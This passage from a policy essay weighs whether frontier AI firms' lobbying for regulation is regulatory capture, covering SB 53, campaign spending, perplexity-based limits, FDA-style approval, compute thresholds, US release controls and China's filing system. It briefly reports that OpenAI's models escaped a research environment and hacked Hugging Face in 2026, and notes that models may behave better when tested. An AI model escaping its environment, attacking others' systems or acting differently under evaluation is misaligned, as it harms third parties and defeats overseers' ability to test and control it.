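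The firm's objection to SB 53 was closer to the argument in Andreessen's 2023 essay. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for start-ups, but said that regulating how companies develop AI could still entrench the biggest ones.

The firm and the incumbents both supported overriding state AI laws. In early 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from differing state rules. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would not have put a national law in their place. Start-ups would find it hardest to follow 50 different laws, so support for a single national law is not in itself evidence of capture. That depends on what the national law requires.

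### Money in the midterms

Campaign money was divided in the same way. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, and chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own groups, which focused on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

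So the start-ups' best-known champion and the president of the company it had most feared were paying for the same campaign. This would be an odd alliance if OpenAI's leaders had wanted a licence to keep out start-ups. Stan (2026) offers a more suspicious explanation in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting some state laws and asking for mandatory federal rules, while the super PACs spent heavily on a national framework that would override the states. In Stan's view, these positions are consistent if the company's real aim is to help write the rules, wherever they are made.

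The spending does not seem to have achieved much. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and pro-safety groups did well, although AI probably decided few votes outside some local contests. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Incumbents can fail to get a law they want, and the investors' prediction is correct only if they succeed.

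### The accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

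A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it in full. He added that Anthropic had a reason to want start-ups to do well, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He preferred a national standard but did not think the country could wait for Congress.

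The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush small companies. Amodei slightly overstated it, since smaller companies that train frontier models still have some lighter duties under SB 53. The point about customers is weaker because it applies only to start-ups that build apps on Anthropic's model. Sacks could reasonably worry about start-ups that train competing models.

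Anthropic might also have gained an advantage over other large companies. It had already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would require little extra work from it and might force a less careful competitor to do more. The former congressional staffer described this strategy to Wei and colleagues. But Anthropic would gain the same advantage if it believed in its policy and wanted every company to have one.

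Sacks has not proven his charge by Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic openly tried to influence the law, but Sacks would also have to show that SB 53 moved policy away from the public interest and towards Anthropic's. SB 53 probably did not do this, because it is a disclosure law that applies most heavily to its own supporters.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on the *All-In* podcast, and that Sacks had repeated his charge of capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting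 for approval.

### OpenAI asks for limits

OpenAI, meanwhile, changed direction again. In July 2026 its models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. On 9 September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common tests, incident reporting and "alignment-evaluation gates" that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). If a government agency decided which models passed, this would be approval regulation, the system Altman had warned against 16 months earlier. If private auditors decided, the effect would depend on whether a company could legally ignore their decisions.

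A few days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman intended to slow down without waiting for Congress. OpenAI also called for common international measurements and reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026). Before the midterms, its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, promised a campaign for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. He told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that the campaign was urgent because the models were progressing rapidly. But the same plan included renaming data centres "AI compute campuses", so at least some of it was public relations for a Congress likely to be less friendly.

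The details came in November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

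Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the limits to loosen as safety methods improved, and argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, it had paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". However, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

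Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using this one as a limit. It leaves out much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Because perplexity is measured before that stage, a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable without breaking the agreement.

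Anthropic was not defending unrestricted development. Amodei had already called for companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

Unlike a licence, a capability limit would stop the leaders first, while companies behind them could keep improving until they reached it. That would be bad for an incumbent with a large lead but attractive to one that fears being overtaken. If the leaders also decided among themselves what counted as an adequate safeguard, they could make it hard for a newcomer to pass the limit with them, and Andreessen's word "cartel" would be more accurate than it was in 2023.

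### Barriers, weak rules or real fear?

The companies' motives might be to keep out competitors, to avoid costly rules, or to reduce a danger they believe in. Statements in favour of "regulation" fit all of these. Different kinds of bill separate them better, because each motive would lead a company to support different ones:

| Proposed rule | Wants barriers | Wants weak rules | Fears the technology |
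|---|---|---|---|
| Costly licence for every developer | supports | opposes | probably supports |
| Strict duties for the largest developers only | opposes | opposes | supports |
| Disclosure of what the leaders already do | mildly supports | accepts, to avoid something stricter | supports, but wants more |

A wish for weak rules explains most of the companies' conduct up to 2025. It fits OpenAI's requests in Brussels, the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047, and Altman's second appearance in the Senate. The argument that the companies wanted licensing to keep out competitors rests mainly on Altman's 2023 proposal, which included lighter rules for small companies and which OpenAI did not pursue for long.

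Fear of the technology is a more plausible motive for Anthropic than for the other companies, because Anthropic leaned towards supporting SB 1047 even though it would have had to comply. But it had first helped to weaken the bill, and its reputation for safety is also good for business. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is also partly consistent with fear, because pausing training is expensive and a company that only wanted favourable rules could have lobbied without doing it. But OpenAI had to do something after its models hacked another business, and proposing its own limits may head off harsher ones.

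One person can also have both motives. Brockman signed the call for capability limits and helped pay for a campaign against state AI laws. Someone might sincerely want strict federal rules and dislike state ones, but the only way to check is to see whether they support a strict federal bill when Congress writes one.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 may provide that test. The most revealing evidence would be the changes companies request in private, especially whether they ask to raise or lower the exemptions for small developers and whether they accept a regulator that can block a model's release. Outside evaluators could also check how much companies lose by pausing. If OpenAI kept its most capable models on hold while competitors released theirs, self-interest would be a much less convincing explanation.

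## How far does frontier AI resemble these industries?

The history of telecom, banking and health care counts against an AI licence only if frontier AI resembles those industries in the ways that mattered. It shares the high cost of entry that helped AT&T. But the harm that AI licences were meant to prevent would fall largely on people outside the market, which makes a safety rule easier to justify than a telephone monopoly. Frontier AI also lacks much of what makes drug review workable, especially reliable tests and a product the regulator can take off the market.

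| | Telecom | Banking | Drugs and devices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | One local company for decades, a few national ones now | Thousands, but ten hold about half the assets | Many, but few for any one disease | About five leaders, with others close behind |
| Cost of entry before any rule | Very high for local wires | Fairly low for a small bank | High for a drug, lower for many devices | Billions of dollars at the frontier |
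| Who bears the harm | Customers, mainly through prices | Depositors, taxpayers, the wider economy | Mostly patients | Possibly people who never used the model |
| Can buyers judge safety? | Usually | Hardly, but insurance covers most deposits | Hardly | Not for the worst dangers |
| Speed of change | Slow for wires, faster for equipment | Slow | Often ten years or more per drug | Months |
| What the rule governs | Price and entry | Entry and safety | Safety, by controlling entry | Safety, by controlling entry (as proposed in 2023) |

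### Entry was already expensive

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business. No licensing requirement had kept others out. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), training GPT-2 cost about $50,000, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did.

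Even these figures leave out most of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. Costs have kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

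A company that can raise this kind of money can also afford a licence, so licensing would do little to protect the leaders from each other. Licensing would be harder on the companies just behind them. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over a year, about 3 and 4 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Followers can save money by reading what the leaders publish or by training on the output of their models, so they should need fewer experiments and be able to put more of their budgets into final training runs. MiniMax put 23 per cent of its budget into final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent, but Z.ai put in only 12 per cent, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the point.

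Entering the AI market is in one respect easier than entering local telephone service was. A newcomer in 1996 had to rent the local Bell company's wires to reach a customer, while an AI start-up can rent computers from several companies and sell over the internet. Some of those companies, including Google and Microsoft, also sell AI, so the start-up may still depend on a competitor.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

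When telephone regulation failed, customers paid too much. If an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most victims would have no connection to the model or its developer. Banking is the closest of the three industries here, because one bank's failure can cause others to fail.

Competition is unlikely to prevent this kind of harm. A patient has a strong reason to avoid a drug that damages the liver, but a programmer choosing a model to write code has little reason to pay more for safeguards against its misuse for biological weapons, and most programmers couldn't check whether those safeguards work. This is a good argument for a safety rule, and the case for AT&T's monopoly had no equivalent.

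It also means that approval would help AI start-ups less than it can help new drug companies, because approval attracts customers only if they care about what the regulator checked. Businesses might pay a premium for a model that has passed a test of whether it leaks their data, but a much smaller premium for one that has passed a test of whether it helps terrorists. The start-up would pay for the second test and gain few sales from it.

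Regulators controlled both prices and entry for the airlines and AT&T, but nobody in the 2023 debate proposed that the government set AI prices. Licensed AI companies could still undercut one another, so a licence would be worth less to them than the old airline rules were to the airlines.

### What drug approval depends on

Marcus had suggested something like the FDA for AI at the May 2023 hearing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked what such a system needs in order to work. Carpenter, who also co-wrote the test for capture, has studied the FDA for decades. They identified several conditions that make compulsory testing and approval possible for drugs, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

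| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, the same for every patient | Developers and users keep modifying models |
| Companies the regulator can identify | Well known | Mostly known for now |
| Tests that measure the risk | Decades of experience with side effects | No established measure of catastrophic risk |
| A regulator that can see the testing | Companies register drugs before trials | Companies disclose unevenly |
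| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers avoid unapproved drugs | Big training runs need large data centres; smaller or foreign ones are harder to see |
| Supporting institutions | Medical professions, insurers, courts | Still at an early stage |

Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of good tests for AI perhaps the most serious problem. Liver damage is a familiar side effect of drugs, and doctors know how to detect it. If a drug harms three patients in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people will produce about nine cases, enough for a rough estimate of the risk. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by running it thousands of times, or even list all the forms it might take.

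The main substitute is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to a bank's stress test, which can cover only disasters that somebody has imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

It is also unclear what the regulator would be approving. A developer can change a model's behaviour with a little extra training, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it do much more. If each change required a new review, the agency would receive an enormous number of applications, but if none did, the model in use might soon have little in common with the one approved.

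Supervision would be difficult too. Bank regulators see hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter, but no agency has anything similar for AI developers. Even the FDA has trouble making companies finish their tests once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had agreed to.

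The number of companies may be the most important condition for the investors' argument. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works better in an industry with few producers, though they say there is no proof. Officials can get to know five laboratories much more easily than 5,000. An honest AI regulator might therefore prefer a concentrated industry because it is easier to supervise, and the leading companies would benefit without lobbying for it.

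Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet, but could develop. Drug regulation took decades to develop. In 1906 Congress let the government remove bad drugs from sale, in 1938 it required a safety review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof that a drug worked. Officials could similarly learn what to measure from registration and reporting rules for AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the obvious objection to this gradual approach, that the world might not recover from the first serious failure.

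### How a fair regulator can favour large companies

The published paper does not discuss capture. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), asked whether approval regulation carries "genuine risks of capture" and left the question open. Carpenter had already addressed part of it in *Protection without Capture* (2004), which built a mathematical model of a drug regulator. In that model, large, established companies do better even though no company has political influence.

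The regulator in the model wants to protect its reputation and finds an approval hard to take back. Patients want the drug quickly, but waiting reveals more about its dangers. By time *t*, the harm observed in trials is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the size of the random variation and z(t) is random noise with variance *t*. Dividing by *t* gives an estimate of μ whose typical error is σ/√t. Four months of evidence therefore leave half as much error as one month, and it takes 16 months to halve it again. The regulator approves the drug once the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

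A regulator is less uncertain about a company that has submitted many drugs, so it gains less by waiting and approves the company's drugs sooner. This can happen even if the company's safety record is worse than average. The regulator also decides faster on the first drug for a disease, because patients have no alternative and press harder for it. That first drug often comes from a large company. Delay also harms a start-up with one product more than a company with 20.

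The same could easily happen with AI. An agency that had reviewed ten OpenAI models would know how the company tests them, and could decide on the eleventh faster than on a newcomer's first. Someone comparing the waiting times might see favouritism, but Carpenter argues that they would look much the same with or without capture. This is a good reply to the accusation of corruption, but the newcomer would still wait longer, and the delay would do more harm in AI because models become outdated quickly. If a model stays competitive for a year, a six-month review uses up half its commercial life.

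Carpenter's 2024 draft offers one reason to worry less about a bad AI rule, which is that for some time it would probably be easier to reverse than drug regulation. Drug regulation is hard to undo because companies, laboratories and doctors have organised themselves around it. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report some test results, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But repealing a rule would not bring back start-ups that had already closed because of it.

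### Compliance costs beside training costs

There seems to be no good public estimate of what it would cost to fully safety-test a frontier model. The most common figures are for complying with the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of development costs. These cover the legal work of understanding the Act and the engineering needed to meet it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17 per cent figure to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues, so it predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to frontier models.

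The table compares two possible costs with actual budgets. The first is €400,000, about $430,000 at 2024 exchange rates. The second is a deliberately high figure of $75 million, the average cost that companies reported for getting a high-risk medical device through the FDA.

| Budget | Amount | Rule costing $430,000 | Rule costing $75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training run | $50,000 | about 9 times the budget | 1,500 times |
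| GPT-3 training run | $2.1 million | 20% | 36 times |
| GPT-4 training run | $41 million | 1% | nearly twice |
| MiniMax, research computing for a year | $141 million | 0.3% | 53% |
| OpenAI, research computing in 2024 | $5 billion | less than 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, all operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | less than 0.01% | 0.4% |

The last figure comes from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic spent $75 million about every nine and a half hours. The same sum would be a serious burden for MiniMax, and no university could pay it for a model the size of GPT-3. A university, or a small developer that gives its model away, would also have no sales to recover the money from.

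The 17 per cent estimate, by contrast, implies a proportional cost, which would not favour large companies. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid $850 million on its 2024 research computing. That is hard to believe, since testing whether a model can help make a virus shouldn't cost 100 times more because the model cost 100 times more to train. Larger models may need more thorough tests, but the cost would probably rise much more slowly than the training budget, leaving small developers with a proportionally heavier burden.

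### When a threshold covers the wrong developers

Small developers would pay nothing if a compute threshold exempted them. Whether it did would depend on how much it costs to reach the threshold. Denain and Wu's method can estimate this cost by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. The chip in Denain and Wu's calculation can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If it achieves a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, both within their ranges, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs roughly $225 million. No university is likely to reach that threshold. But if the threshold were 10^24 operations, a run that reached it would cost only about $2.2 million, and a well-funded academic project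 might need a licence.

Even a high threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the $225 million run would cost about $38 million after five years and about $6 million after ten. By then, a model that only the leaders could afford in 2023 would be a routine project for a small company, but it would still need a licence.

The same threshold could also miss dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major AI rule was based on the assumption that developers improve their models mainly by making the first stage of training bigger. Developers have since found other ways, such as training models further to reason through problems, so a model could become much more capable without exceeding the threshold.

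Lowering the threshold over time, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also require licences from more of the small developers the threshold was supposed to protect. A capability test would avoid this problem in principle, but small developers would first have to pay for the test.

### A licence for something nobody can recall

A licence might require the developer to keep enough control of a model after release to withdraw it, install better safeguards or see who was using it. No open-weight model could qualify, however carefully its developer had tested it, because nobody can recall the published copies.

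A law could instead require a single approval before publication. This would leave open-weight models legal, but even a fair regulator would have reason to treat them more strictly. Suppose it believes that a model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage if its developer kept control and could shut it down, but $50 billion if it were public. The expected harm is $10 million from a controlled release and $500 million from an open one. Even if the public gained $200 million from the open release and $100 million from the controlled one, the regulator would approve the controlled release and refuse the open one.

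Gurley and Andreessen would see this outcome as the capture they had warned about, because the law would remove the competition that Gurley thought the incumbents feared most. The government would be suppressing open-weight models, much as Stigler's butter producers wanted it to suppress margarine. Start-ups that build on free models would have to buy access from the licensed companies, which might well be their competitors. Academics could examine the most capable models only on the developers' terms.

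Supporters of licensing can answer that margarine never threatened people who didn't eat it. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk, and a small developer could not compensate them. If the danger is real, the rule serves the public even though closed-model companies profit from it, so it would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Philip Wallach, reviewing their book, called that definition "exceptionally demanding", so some companies that deserve suspicion may fall outside it.

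The strength of each reply depends on the model. In 2023 the investors had the better case about existing models. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any of them were dangerous enough, yet the Blumenthal–Hawley outline would have covered GPT-4. The safety argument is stronger for models that can carry out attacks by themselves. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could at least pause its own training, but it could have done little about thousands of copies on other people's computers.

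The investors can also object that an American licence might reduce competition without preventing the harm. MiniMax and Z.ai publish most of their models, and Americans could download them even if American companies were barred from publishing theirs. Carpenter and Ezell argue that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs because the harm can spread so easily. If American models were well ahead, a national licence could still delay the release of the most dangerous abilities and give hospitals and software companies some time to prepare, but a smaller lead would give them less time.

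## What has happened to competition in AI since 2023?

Congress has not adopted an AI licence since 2023, so the American record is not a direct test of the investors' prediction. Even without a licence requirement, three companies lead the US market, although OpenAI, far ahead in 2023, lost much of its share to the other two. China requires companies to clear public chatbots with the government, but several Chinese start-ups founded in 2023 became serious competitors. Since June 2026, however, the Trump administration has influenced when American companies release their best models, without any new law.

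### The legal position in the United States

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Developers had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests, but they didn't need permission to proceed. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule on regular reporting.

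Trump signed his own order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with outside partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as powerful, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

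The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared their plan to an "FDA for AI". The Hoover Institution describes the final order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, praised the order for forbidding a licensing regime, California Insider reported.

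### An informal licence

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export law, which can treat giving a foreign citizen access to a technology as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had first asked the company to hold the models back and had failed to persuade it.

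The department let a small group of American cybersecurity organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the reversal a major change after repeated "flip-flopping". According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The commerce secretary said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises.

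On 26 June, without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the administration had approved, though it said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The administration agreed to a broad release on 8 July. In mid-July, two people told CNBC that officials were also dictating which companies could use future models early, but a White House official denied that the White House gave approvals for releases (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a repost of the CNBC story).

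*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licence. That was almost literally true for 18 days in June, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer two of its models to foreign citizens. Since then companies have been free to refuse a request for delay, but they would do so knowing what happened to Anthropic.

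This informal licence hurt two of the market's leaders first, so it would be odd to call it protection for incumbents. Anthropic lost its newest products for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had to hold back a general release for 12 days. But the secrecy could make the system worse for a newcomer than an ordinary licence, because an AI start-up can't read a classified test before designing a product. Telephone makers in the 1970s could read the FCC's standard in advance. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author as the think tank's article, reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

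Early access may also distort competition among customers. If a security company gets a new model a month before its competitors, it can find and fix more of its clients' software flaws, and officials now have a say in which companies get early access.

Critics on the left and right worry more about political favouritism than about regulatory capture. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold up one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI equivalent of the FDA to punish companies that are out of favour. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, which makes the suspicion reasonable, though the Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate. Gurley and Andreessen had warned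 that the biggest companies would control the regulator, but in this case officials had power over those companies.

### Bills that would create a real licence

The United States still formally relies on self-regulation at the federal level. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the administration and the companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors, but the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

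Several proposals in Congress would go much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills that would also let the government block dangerous models but would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman proposed in 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

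The most severe proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would also set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for other advanced work. Developers would have to give the department full access to their data centres and computer systems. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years and that the department could redefine "advanced" as the technology improved. A start-up therefore could not know when it began whether it would need a permit two years later. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

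### Concentration without a licence

The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies with a clear lead in advanced AI. All three were training large language models before 2023. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, has estimated how much of businesses' spending on access to language models went to each:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
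| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

Menlo's figures are only a rough guide, because Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and the figures come partly from surveys. They also leave out consumers, among whom ChatGPT has been much stronger.

The three companies' combined share rose from 69 to 88 per cent as smaller companies fell behind. This looks like the outcome the investors feared, but no licence caused it. The three were also competing hard with each other, and OpenAI lost almost half its share. Their contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index barely changed, from about 2,690 points in 2023 to 2,770 in 2025, because OpenAI's decline offset the growth of the other two.

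The most successful American entrant since 2023 is xAI, which Elon Musk founded that year. It released its first chatbot in November 2023 and was among the five developers with the most computing power by late 2025. Musk and Ilya Sutskever could both raise billions of dollars more easily than almost anyone else. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and raised about $3 billion for a new company, Safe Superintelligence, before it had a product.

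Companies with less money often gave up. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff the following March. Amazon did much the same with Adept, and Google with the founders of Character.AI. These start-ups did not need a federal licence. They mostly lacked money for computing, as Altman had expected.

The investors could still be right, because they predicted what a licence would do, and it could make an already concentrated market more concentrated. If xAI had needed a six-month review before releasing its first model, it would have gone much longer without customers, while OpenAI and Google already had them.

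### How far open-weight models trail

American developers remained free to publish open-weight models, which Gurley had called the biggest threat to incumbents. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, posed the most dramatic challenge. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that reasons step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several math and programming tests. Days later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips.

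DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. The run used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 per cent of the threshold for Biden's reporting requirement. An American licensing rule with that threshold would have exempted V3, and could not have bound its developer in Hangzhou.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. This lag lets the leading developers charge high prices for the hardest work, but not for long, because a task that only an expensive model can do in January may be possible with a free one by summer.

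Businesses have been slower to switch to open-weight models than the small lag would suggest. Menlo estimated that these models made up 11 per cent of business use in 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. They had about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models. Programmers who use OpenRouter probably care more about price, while a bank may pay extra for technical support and avoid Chinese models. OpenAI also published two open-weight models in August 2025, though they were weaker than its paid models.

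### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, are the best available test of a rule that requires permission before launch. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. They do not cover research or AI that a company develops only for its own use, so a developer can train a model without permission. The procedure is officially called a filing, but a company that launches a chatbot without completing it risks having to shut the chatbot down.

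The company first tests its own service against a technical standard. Under the 2024 version, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting the overthrow of the government to discrimination and breach of copyright. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

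The company then sends its results, a description of its training data and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there review the application, often test the chatbot themselves, and send the application to the national office for a decision. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

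The national office had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the system as a government veto over AI products. The government does have that power, but officials have approved hundreds of products. Many are minor services from banks, carmakers and local technology companies, however, and the government does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies never apply.

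New companies did not obviously do worse than established ones under China's filing system. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until officials cleared the first group of services on 31 August. That group also included Baichuan, a start-up about five months old. Moonshot, founded in March 2023, opened its chatbot Kimi to the public that November. DeepSeek started in July 2023, weeks before the rules took effect, and released its first models by the end of the year. Moonshot and DeepSeek both went on to become two of China's best-known AI developers, even if the filing system may have delayed them.

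The process can still be hard on a small company. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its first application had failed for unclear reasons, so the company had to guess what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after months. Baidu, by contrast, had revenue from search advertising to support it while it waited.

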